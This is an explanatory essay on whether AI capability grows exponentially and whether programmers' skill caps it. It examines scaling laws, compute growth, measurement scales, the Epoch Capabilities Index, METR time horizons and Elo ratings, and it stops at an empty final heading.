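# Is AI improving exponentially, and is it limited by the skill of the people who program it?

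## The two claims and the background they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Its best-known products are large language models, which continue a text one piece at a time and, after further training, can hold conversations, write software and do mathematics. They have improved fast for about a decade. People disagree about how long that can continue, and two claims often come up in the dispute, usually presented as if they couldn't both be true.

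The exponential claim is that AI capability multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period of time. If capability is C₀ today and the yearly factor is g, capability after t years is C₀ × gᵗ. A capability that doubles every year (g = 2) grows 8-fold in three years, while one that doubles every four months (g = 8) grows 512-fold. People who make the claim usually mean a particular quantity, often the length of task that a model can finish, which the research organisation METR has found to double every few months.

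Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), makes about as strong a version of the exponential claim as anyone in the industry. He runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so he knows the systems well but also has a stake in the answer. He writes that AI's scaling laws (fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it) predict an exponential rise in general cognitive ability as computing power grows. He thinks another year or two of this would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning machines that work on their own and have Nobel-level ability in many fields. He was a little more careful in an earlier essay, from January 2026, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). There he wrote that AI is at most a few years from beating humans at essentially everything if the exponential continues, which he called "not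 certain".

The author-limit claim is that the competence of the people who write a machine's code caps the quality of the code, which in turn caps the machine's performance. The idea dates back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace remarked that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A sensible defender today would concede that a machine can be faster than its authors and never tire. But on this view it can't have a better method than the one they gave it, and faster chips only carry out that method sooner. Handing the coding to an AI system wouldn't help either, because that system also has human authors and the same limit applies to it. If this is right, the next few years should bring cheaper and faster machines whose judgement levels off around that of good engineers, and anything beyond that has to wait for better engineers.

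### What people write and what training sets

In an ordinary program, somebody has written every rule. To make such a program invent plausible first names, for example, a programmer has to work out what makes a name plausible (many start with a consonant, few have three consonants in a row) and type that in as instructions. If the programmer overlooks a pattern, the program will have no rule for it. For software of this kind, the author-limit claim is at least close to true.

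Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) does the same job by learning. It is a 200-line Python program that reads a file of about 32,000 names and adjusts 4,192 numbers, called the model's weights, which start out random. The 200 lines contain no rules about names, but they include the model's training code, the human-readable program that runs the learning process.

In each step of training, the program takes one name from the file and, at each position in it, uses the weights to compute a probability for each of 27 possible next symbols (26 letters and a marker for where a name starts or ends). It then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the symbol that actually comes next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and grows as the probability gets smaller. A calculus procedure called backpropagation shows whether a small increase in each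 weight would raise or lower the loss. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss, then moves on to the next name.

After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss has dropped from around 3.3 to around 2.37. Blind guessing gives the starting figure, since −ln(1/27) ≈ 3.3. The final figure means that the program now typically gives the right letter a probability of about 1 in 11, up from 1 in 27. This modest gain is enough for it to produce names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". Whatever it has learned about consonants is stored in the weights, which Karpathy says "are the knowledge of the model". Anyone who wants city names or short poems can swap the file without changing the rest of the code.

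The gap between the amount of code and the number of weights gets much wider in larger models. *nanoGPT*, an earlier program by Karpathy, has a training loop of about 300 lines and a model definition of about 300 more. It can train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. It can also load the weights OpenAI trained, which come in four sizes, the largest with 1,558 million, according to the documentation hosted by Mintlify. The same code therefore handles a model with more than twelve times as many weights. A whole chat system takes more code, but still only around 8,000 lines in another Karpathy project, which Simon Willison describes in *nanochat*. That code covers training, use and a web page to chat on, for a model of about 561 million weights. Models of the GPT-4 class have hundreds of billions.

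The people who build these systems still matter. A short program can take a lot of skill to find, and Karpathy describes his 200 lines as the end of a decade of simplifying. Commercial systems also need a good deal that his program leaves out. Engineers filter and mix trillions of words of text, spread the arithmetic over thousands of chips and tune dozens of settings. According to Karpathy, none of this alters the core algorithm, but a wrong detail at full scale can waste millions of dollars. The example does show that a learning system's code describes how to acquire a skill and doesn't contain the skill itself.

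### Compute, benchmarks and the frontier

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model, is the resource that has grown most visibly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year over the last decade. This is because each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute and companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars.

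A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One famous benchmark, ImageNet, requires programs to sort photographs into categories. Benchmarks also let researchers measure algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance as methods and code improve. The compute needed to match the ImageNet score of AlexNet, the winning program of 2012, has fallen by roughly two-thirds each year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates for modern models as high as a sixfold reduction a year. Algorithmic progress is the measure that reflects the skill of the people who write the code, and it has been rapid for most of the decade.

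A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so which models qualify changes over time. GPT-2 was a frontier model in 2019. According to Willison, training a model slightly better than GPT-2 now takes twelve hours on a rented machine at about $24 an hour, and so costs a little under $300. Training a present-day frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months.

Multiplying the three yearly factors (1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms) gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold yearly growth in what they call effective compute. They warn that every factor is uncertain and that the errors compound. The figure measures inputs, which can grow exponentially even if capability does not. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one equal step of capability, capability grows linearly, by one step a year. If capability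 is proportional to effective compute, it grows tenfold a year. If it is proportional to the square root of effective compute, it grows about 3.2-fold a year, which is still exponential. Genewein and colleagues regard linear growth, exponential growth and anything in between as possible.

This affects how much we can conclude from Amodei's sentence. The scaling laws that researchers have fitted relate performance to compute, data and model size, and they have predicted well over a limited range. They don't include time as a variable. Performance can grow exponentially over time only if somebody keeps supplying exponentially more compute and performance is measured on a scale where doubling is meaningful.

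### The four combinations

The first claim is about how fast AI improves over time, and the second is about whether its programmers' skill limits that improvement. A person can accept or reject each claim independently, so there are four possible positions.

| | No author limit | Author limit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth is exponential | Compute and better methods keep multiplying capability, and the builders' skill sets no bound | The builders' skill holds growth back by a constant factor, or sets a ceiling that is still far off |
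| Growth is not exponential | Something else holds capability down: data, money, energy, diminishing returns | Machines level off near the competence of the people who build them |

Amodei holds that AI is improving exponentially and is not limited by its programmers' skill. In an older essay on The Technium, *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly denies the exponential growth without appealing to programmers' competence. Kelly had asked AI researchers whether performance was improving exponentially. He reports that they could point to exponential growth in processors and data, but not to any measure of intelligence that kept doubling. Error rates on tasks such as speech recognition were also approaching zero, where improvement would have to stop. Part of this is now out of date, because METR's task lengths measure output and do double. Kelly could still reply that task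 length is not intelligence, and his point about error rates holds for any test with a perfect score.

Genewein and colleagues name seven things that might slow AI down, among them a shortage of good training data, costs that outgrow investment and deliberate regulation. Bad programming is not on the list. The closest item is the possibility that large neural networks are the wrong design altogether, which would mean that the whole research field had failed to find the right idea, not that an engineer had coded it badly. Someone who expects AI to stall therefore has plenty of reasons that don't depend on the author-limit claim, and a stall would not prove that claim.

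### A slowdown or a ceiling

Whether exponential growth can coexist with a limit set by programmers' skill depends on how that limit affects growth. If clumsy code wastes half of all compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, then each level of effective compute arrives log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 years late, or a bit under four months. If the code wastes nine tenths, the delay is a full year. In both cases the curve shifts later but keeps its shape and doubling time.

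Weak engineering could do more harm by slowing the rate of growth itself. If capability doubles every eight months but better teams would have doubled it every four, then after two years it has grown 8-fold instead of 64-fold, and the gap keeps widening. That difference matters a great deal to anyone making plans, but the slower growth is still exponential.

If programmers' limited skill puts a ceiling K on what any system can do, growth has to flatten as it nears K and can't stay exponential for long. A ceiling ten times higher would leave room for only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more doublings, or about thirteen months of growth at four months per doubling. But growth well below a ceiling can look just like growth without one, so exponential growth to date doesn't rule a ceiling out.

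People of ordinary human ability designed the computer chips whose long-running exponential improvement is known as Moore's law. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining this improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. As the work got harder, the industry offset human limits by adding people, and the exponential improvement continued for decades. For AI, Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to tell which of their seven obstacles extra effort could similarly offset and which would halt progress for years.

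### Three questions inside the author-limit claim

People contribute to a learning system at several points, and the phrase "the skill of the people who program it" doesn't distinguish between them. One question is whether the people who write the training code must themselves know what the finished system knows. The names example suggests not. Somebody who has never heard of Pokémon could put a list of Pokémon names into Karpathy's program and get passable new ones out. But inventing names is a simple skill, and the patterns in the list came from the people who coined the names.

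AI may be limited by its teachers and graders. The teachers are the people whose writing fills the training data. The graders are the human raters, other models or automatic checks that score a model's answers in later training. Genewein and colleagues call the first worry the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that a system trained mainly on human products stays within the concepts humans already have. They call the second the "evaluation problem", the difficulty of reliably scoring work that is better than anything the scorers could do. Neither has much to do with programming skill, since even perfect training code would face both.

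The remaining factor is code quality in the narrow sense, which could either slow progress or cap it. According to Genewein and colleagues, a system's code and design affect both how capable it could become in principle, given ideal data and unlimited compute, and how efficiently it turns real data and compute into ability. Inefficient code causes a delay or a longer doubling time, as worked through above. A design that can't represent some skill, whatever the data, would impose a true ceiling, and the system's designers would have put it there. That ceiling would last until somebody found a better design, so its duration depends on how fast methods and code improve, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the futurist Ray Kurzweil argued about in 2011.

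## What "exponential" means and why the choice of scale decides it

People usually state the speed of AI progress as a doubling time, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. If the doubling time is d months, a quantity that starts at C₀ reaches C₀ × 2^(t/d) after t months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. A doubling time of 24 months, the usual figure for Moore's law, gives a yearly factor of 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4, and one of seven months gives 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every 12 / log₂ g months, so tenfold yearly growth means doubling every 3.6 months.

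A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, even if it grows slowly. Savings that earn 2% a year grow exponentially, though they take 35 years to double. The series 10, 20, 40, 80 is exponential because each value is twice the one before. The series 10, 30, 50, 70 starts faster, but it isn't exponential because it adds 20 each time, so its factors shrink (3, then 1.7, then 1.4). When a quantity keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as the entire amount before it.

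### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

This arithmetic only works if dividing one value by another gives a meaningful number, which depends on the kind of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in 1946. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies it to AI and distinguishes the types by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

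| Scale | Everyday example | Harmless changes to the numbers | Growth claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any change that keeps the order | "Better than last year" |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, add any number | "This year's gain was twice last year's" |
| Ratio | Length, money, kelvins | Multiply by a positive number | "Twice as much as last year" |

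Temperature shows why a scale's zero matters. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that people can build a scale from familiar reference points, such as the freezing and boiling of water. Zero on the Celsius scale is just the point where water freezes.

Suppose a thermometer reads 10, 20 and 40 °C at hourly intervals. The Celsius readings double every hour, but in Fahrenheit they are 50, 68 and 104, which rise by factors of about 1.4 and 1.5. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, they are 283, 293 and 313, and the factors are only about 1.04 and 1.07. The doubling depends on where the Celsius scale has its zero. On all three scales, though, the second rise is twice the first. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, can therefore show that gains keep doubling, but only a ratio scale, such as kelvins, can show that the quantity itself does.

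An ordinal scale can't even show that much. If everyone ranks four AI models in the same order, someone could label them 1, 2, 3, 4 and report steady progress, or 1, 2, 4, 8 and report exponential progress. The labels 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 would suggest that progress is approaching a limit of 2. If we know only the order, all three sets of labels are equally correct.

The author-limit claim can be tested with a simpler scale than the exponential claim, which requires a ratio scale. "No machine outperforms its authors" is a claim about order, so one machine that clearly outperformed its authors would refute it, even if nobody could say by how much.

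### Lewis's argument that capability has no such scale

In *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argues that nobody has a scale of this kind for AI capability. He starts from the premise that anyone who says AI is improving exponentially, is hitting a wall, or has just made a big leap needs a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Claims of "exponential" or "ten times better" also require the scale to have a true zero.

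He then observes that a test result is two steps away from what people want to know. The result has to reflect the thing tested, and the thing tested has to reflect the ability people care about. Scores can preserve the order of ability fairly easily. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, even if the test is mediocre, but nobody would call the first person 50% better. For scores to preserve gaps and ratios as well, both steps have to work almost like laws of nature.

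Some abilities can be meaningfully compared as ratios. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football ability is harder to compare this way. Running speed has a ratio scale and helps a player, but Zinedine Zidane's greatness as a footballer did not come from running ten times faster than everyone else.

Lewis's next premise is that AI tests are much more like the maths test than the sprint. A model that scores zero usually has some ability, and one that scores 100% hasn't necessarily mastered the subject. The value of a percentage point in between can also vary widely. An autopilot may become usable only with the last fraction of a percent, whereas a system that only occasionally makes a scientific breakthrough might already transform science. An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, adds that the choice of tasks can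 distort the scale. If a benchmark happens to contain many tasks of similar difficulty, a small real gain produces a big jump in score.

If these premises hold, we can learn from test results roughly which model is better, but not by how much. The same progress can then look like a straight line or an explosion, depending on the scale of the vertical axis. Lewis illustrates this with two well-known charts and considers them essentially the same picture. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates jointly from many benchmarks, and it rises in nearly a straight line. The other shows METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, and it shoots upward.

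*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in chess. A fixed gain in a player's rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor. If a program's rating rises steadily, it therefore improves linearly in rating points but exponentially in odds, and it is unclear which description is better.

Lewis accepts that people can do somewhat more than rank things. Most people would say, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. This rough sense of the gaps is enough to rule out absurd scales, such as the ECI raised to the 250th power, but it helps much less in choosing between two scales that both look reasonable.

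A reader commenting on Lewis's essay objects that AI capability might yet get a proper scale, as temperature did. Thermometers based on different physical effects agree only at the points where their makers set them to match, and it took many years to settle on a system. Lewis thinks the same could happen for AI, but notes that the old thermometers differed only by small distortions, while progress in AI can look straight on one measure and exponential on another. That is a much bigger difference, and nobody yet has a theory that would resolve it.

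### Converting index points into working time

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. However, it does not claim that a score of zero means no capability, and it says that absolute scores mean nothing by themselves. It chose the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. On an earlier version, according to Lewis, GPT-5 scored 2.7. Dividing 150 by 130 therefore does not show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

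Equal steps on the ECI may not represent equal differences in ability. The ECI is a statistical model that estimates ability and test difficulty together, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a disagreement about what such models measure. Some researchers defend the intervals or ratios between scores, because saying that one student has twice another's odds of answering correctly is meaningful. Others reply that any transformation of the ability scores that preserves their order gives an equally valid model, which would leave only an ordinal scale.

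Whatever its status, the index has a simple relation to time horizons. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports about the same rate for the 80% horizon among the models in METR's sample. So if the ECI rises by r points a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(r/5). At 15 points a year that makes three doublings, or a factor of eight. An imaginary series of models that starts at 150 points and one hour would develop like this:

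| Month | ECI | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 155 | 2 hours |
| 8 | 160 | 4 hours |
| 12 | 165 | 8 hours |

The index adds 5 points at each step while the horizon doubles, so the index grows linearly and the horizon grows exponentially. Still, either one can be calculated from the other. They also give the same forecasts, since the horizon reaches eight hours in the same month that the index reaches 165. Two people could therefore disagree about whether this growth is linear or exponential and still expect the same models on the same dates.

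Researchers switch between the two views to suit their analysis. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses the logarithm of the time horizon because progress is approximately linear on that scale. Naam does the reverse and interprets the ECI as reflecting exponential growth in capabilities.

The actual rate is close to the one in the example. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without this feature, the rate is 6 points a year. By the five-point rule, the time horizon grows roughly sevenfold a year at the first rate and 2.3-fold at the second.

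The rule is only an average, though. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are almost exactly 5 points apart in Epoch AI's data, so the horizon should have doubled between them. Lewis gives their 50% horizons as 293 and 719 minutes, a factor of about 2.5. At 80% success, his figures imply a factor of only about 1.4. Naam's larger complaint is that the rule fails outside the benchmark. He compares its estimates with the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in real work, and finds them 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google.

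### From longer tasks to "more capable"

Writers can easily switch from one scale to another without noticing. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that economies built around growth make advanced AI more dangerous. As part of that argument, they conclude from a seven-month doubling of the 80% time horizon that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year", and that at this rate systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years.

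A seven-month doubling time does multiply task length by 3.3 each year and by about 1,250 over six years. Assuming that the trend will last six years is risky, but that is a normal risk in forecasting. The argument fails when it applies these factors to capability, because the data can't establish that capability is proportional to task length. If capability instead rises with the logarithm of task length, the same data show an equal gain every year. Six years would then bring about ten equal steps, one for each doubling, and would not tell us how many times more capable the systems had become.

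O'Neill and colleagues sensibly warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. But even if it held for every task in the economy, somebody would still have to show that a model which can do tasks twice as long is twice as capable. METR also cautions, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in that time than to a day's work by an experienced professional who knows the job.

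Lewis shows that the proportional reading has strange implications. The 50% horizon grew by 426 minutes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from 293 minutes to 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade was a greater advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would also be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

He admits that the first example may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, the measurements are very uncertain at that length, and on the 80% horizon the upgrade was only 40% as large as all the earlier gains combined. But any quantity that keeps doubling will produce more examples like this.

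The argument is strong but not conclusive. When a bank balance doubles, nobody finds it absurd that the latest doubling added as much as all the earlier years together. The same claim sounds absurd for AI because people have a feeling for how much better the new model was, and that feeling could be wrong. Still, O'Neill and colleagues have to defend proportionality, because their conclusion depends on it.

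### Kelly's objection and scales that matter in their own right

O'Neill and colleagues also cite training compute, which doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, as a sign that AI capabilities are growing exponentially. But compute is an input, and Kelly objects on The Technium that only the inputs are growing exponentially. The problem, he says, is that we have "no ruler to measure the continuum of intelligence", or even a working definition of it. He still concludes that AI is improving steadily, and that this gives people decades to adapt.

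Kelly's objection is sound, but it doesn't support his conclusion. If nobody can measure intelligence, he can't know that it is growing steadily either, and his claim that we have decades of extra time depends on steady growth.

*Artificiality's First Exam* proposes to measure intelligence in bits, the basic unit of information. Bits have a true zero and can be added together, so they would at least provide a ratio scale. They wouldn't entirely settle whether growth is exponential, because n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. If the number of bits grows linearly, the number of possibilities grows exponentially, and someone would still have to decide which of the two is the amount of intelligence.

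A better reply starts from Kelly's own view that the usefulness of AI may be increasing exponentially, if only one could measure it. He notes that electricity became vastly more useful over the past century without any exponential growth in its quality. Some measures of usefulness exist, and they matter whether or not they track intelligence. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* lists several with natural units, including time horizons, the profits of AI agents and studies of how much faster people work with AI.

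Working time has a true zero, and employers pay for much labour by the hour. A model that can do tasks twice as long might therefore be roughly twice as productive, even if it isn't twice as intelligent. Despite his doubts, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option. A doubling of unemployment would obviously matter, while it's hard to say whether anyone should care about an ECI of 300.

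The exponential claim is easier to defend when it names a quantity of this kind. People can check whether "the time horizon doubles every few months" without agreeing on what intelligence is. But that claim covers only the time horizon, which is loosely linked to economic value. Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went from a 20% loss in productivity to perhaps a 20% gain, with many caveats. Revenue is closer to what people care about, but it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product.

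A true ratio scale doesn't make a trend safe to extend, either. Another commenter on Lewis's essay likes revenue as a measure, but points out that if Anthropic's growth continued, in about three years the company would be earning as much as the rest of the world economy produces.

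## Scores, ratings, indices and prediction error as measures

Most charts of AI progress show a test score, a rating, an index or an error rate, none of which is measured in dollars or hours. These measures can also show very different rates of progress. Between 2023 and 2025, the best ECI score rose faster and faster, while OpenAI's models barely improved at predicting text.

### Benchmark accuracy

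A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI later corrected the faulty problems and reduced the set to 43. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that version in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to show which of two good models is better.

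That is almost a twentyfold rise in 14 months, and it can't happen again on the same test because scores can't exceed 100%. An accuracy curve has to flatten near the top even if the models are improving faster than ever, so a score that levels off at 97% is not evidence that AI has stopped improving. The curve often starts out flat too, since weak models all score close to zero on a very hard test, however much their abilities differ.

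Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went through much of this curve in about six months. The test consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model scored 0.50% at the launch in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. Whether progress sped up over those months depends on how the gains are calculated. The last column below treats each score as a chance of success and converts it into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

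| Period | Points gained per month | Monthly factor, score | Monthly factor, odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to July | 7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| July to September | 24 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The score's growth accelerated sharply when measured in points but slowed when measured by its growth factor, while the odds roughly tripled every month. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but more scores wouldn't settle which of these measures to use.

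GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The lower score can be compared with other models' scores because the Foundation uses the same harness for every company's models. The other harness included features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its context, the text it keeps track of while it works. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and here OpenAI's features raised the score by about 37 points.

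The true maximum may also be below 100%, because some tests contain bad questions. Stanford HAI (2026) cites a review that found that the share of invalid questions on widely used benchmarks ranged from 2% to 42%. A test can still show whether people or machines do better if both take it under fair conditions, and that comparison is enough to test the author-limit claim.

### Ratings from contests

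A rating doesn't require an answer key. It is calculated from a list of contests and their winners, such as chess games, or pairs of chatbot answers from which users of the website Arena pick the better one. In chess, players use the Elo system. If two players have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

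After each game, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, with more points changing hands when the result is surprising. If the maximum change is 20 points, a player with a 64% chance of winning gains 20 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 7 points for a win and loses 20 × 0.64 ≈ 13 for a defeat. Over many games, the ratings settle where the predicted results match the actual ones.

The formula contains only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change nothing. That makes Elo an interval scale, on which a player with 2,800 points isn't twice as good as one with 1,400. But as Lewis explains, the same results also support a ratio scale. The Bradley-Terry model, on which Elo rests, gives each player a strength s = 10^(R/400) and puts A's chance of beating B at

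P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

The odds that A beats B are then s_A to s_B. Where the model works, "twice as strong" has a definite meaning, which is twice the odds of winning against every opponent. A player with zero strength always loses. The model also makes testable predictions. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. The model would fail badly for rock-paper-scissors strategies, where A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

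A gain of about 120 Elo points doubles a player's odds against a fixed opponent. Chess programs gained very roughly 50 points a year for several decades, so their odds doubled about every 2.4 years.

These ratios lose their meaning outside the contest. If one model beats another 99.9% of the time on Codeforces, a programming competition, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, or a lead of 1,200 Elo points. Lewis points out that this doesn't make it 1,000 times better at programming, because most programming isn't a competition against another programmer. Odds also depend on how much luck a game involves. The stronger player wins a tennis match more reliably than the stronger team wins a football match, so an equal gap in skill can produce very different odds.

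Lewis doubts that winning odds fully capture skill even in chess. The best programs never lose to people, so by that measure they would be infinitely stronger, but much of their record comes from never making a clear mistake. Games between these programs would mostly end in draws if they began from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. The choice of positions affects how far apart the programs appear to be.

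Chatbot ratings also depend on the tastes of the users who judge them. Stanford HAI reports research suggesting that a high rank on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. A company can raise its model's rating by learning what Arena's voters like, even if the model hasn't become more capable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks saturate, no single one covers the whole history of AI. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 largely saturated the tests of GPT-3's time, while giving most modern tests to GPT-2 would make little sense. The ECI combines many tests into one long scale using item response theory, a method from education. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this method lets examiners compare students who took exams of different difficulty.

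The input is a table of models, benchmarks and scores, with many gaps. Epoch AI assumes that the score of a model on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

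The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so A's capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, and since σ(2) ≈ 0.88, B's capability is 2. B also scores 50% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model C is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 73%. Since σ(1) ≈ 0.73, C's capability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty, which makes it 3. C is therefore 3 units above A.

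Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the whole table, then rescales the capabilities into ECI points. The ECI has no maximum, so unlike accuracy it can keep rising. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

These are the scores of some leading models:

| Model | Released | ECI |
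|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by 11 November 2026 | 174 |

The latest record comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. All the scores are estimates (Epoch AI's 90% range for o1-mini is 133 to 138), and Epoch AI's pages sometimes differ by a point or so.

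From GPT-4 to o1-mini, the best score rose by about 7 points a year. Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024 and finds that growth was 90% faster afterwards, at about 15 points a year. Its later estimate, for the period since September 2024, is the 14 points a year mentioned earlier. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra fits this well, at about 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7 points above the roughly 167 that the index would have reached by November 2026 if it had risen by 14 points a year from o1-mini's score. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is about 19 points a year. One model can be an outlier, so it's too early to call this a new trend.

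The public series leaves out companies' unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic that included some of them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR concluded that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi says one could still argue, from released models alone, that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

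A single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by field. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and has a record 170 in maths, but it trails 164 to 167 in software engineering.

### How the curve sets the size of a step

The logistic curve, not the benchmark data, determines the spacing of ECI scores. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 75% on a benchmark counts as 1.1 units of capability, as does a rise from 97% to 99%. If Epoch AI had used a straight line, the first rise would count for more than twelve times as much as the second.

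*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, bases its choice of a logistic curve on the simple assumption that accuracy generally rises about linearly with capability. The curve is nearly straight in the middle and flattens towards 0% and 100%, the limits of accuracy. But Lewis notes that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well, and each would space the models differently.

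He considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. To show why, he replaces each model's ECI score with its rank and finds that the two correlate at about 0.97, so a chart of ranks looks much the same. This defence is slightly worrying because rank is a very poor measure of speed. If a company released one big upgrade in a hundred small instalments, it would add a hundred ranks, and AI would seem to have progressed very quickly.

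Lewis's more serious objection is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark was only slightly harder than the last and separated models over a smaller range of ability, scores could still climb as quickly as ever. Item response theory can detect this because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope along with the models' capabilities. But this works only if all benchmarks follow the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching, and real benchmarks do so to varying degrees. Without that assumption, the method recovers only the order of the models.

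The ECI uses the same mathematics as Elo. On any benchmark, the odds of a right answer are e^(α(C − D)), so a steady rise in C multiplies those odds by a constant factor each year. The ECI's nearly straight line is therefore compatible with exponential growth in the odds of answering test questions correctly, but it provides little evidence about growth in anything else.

### Prediction error

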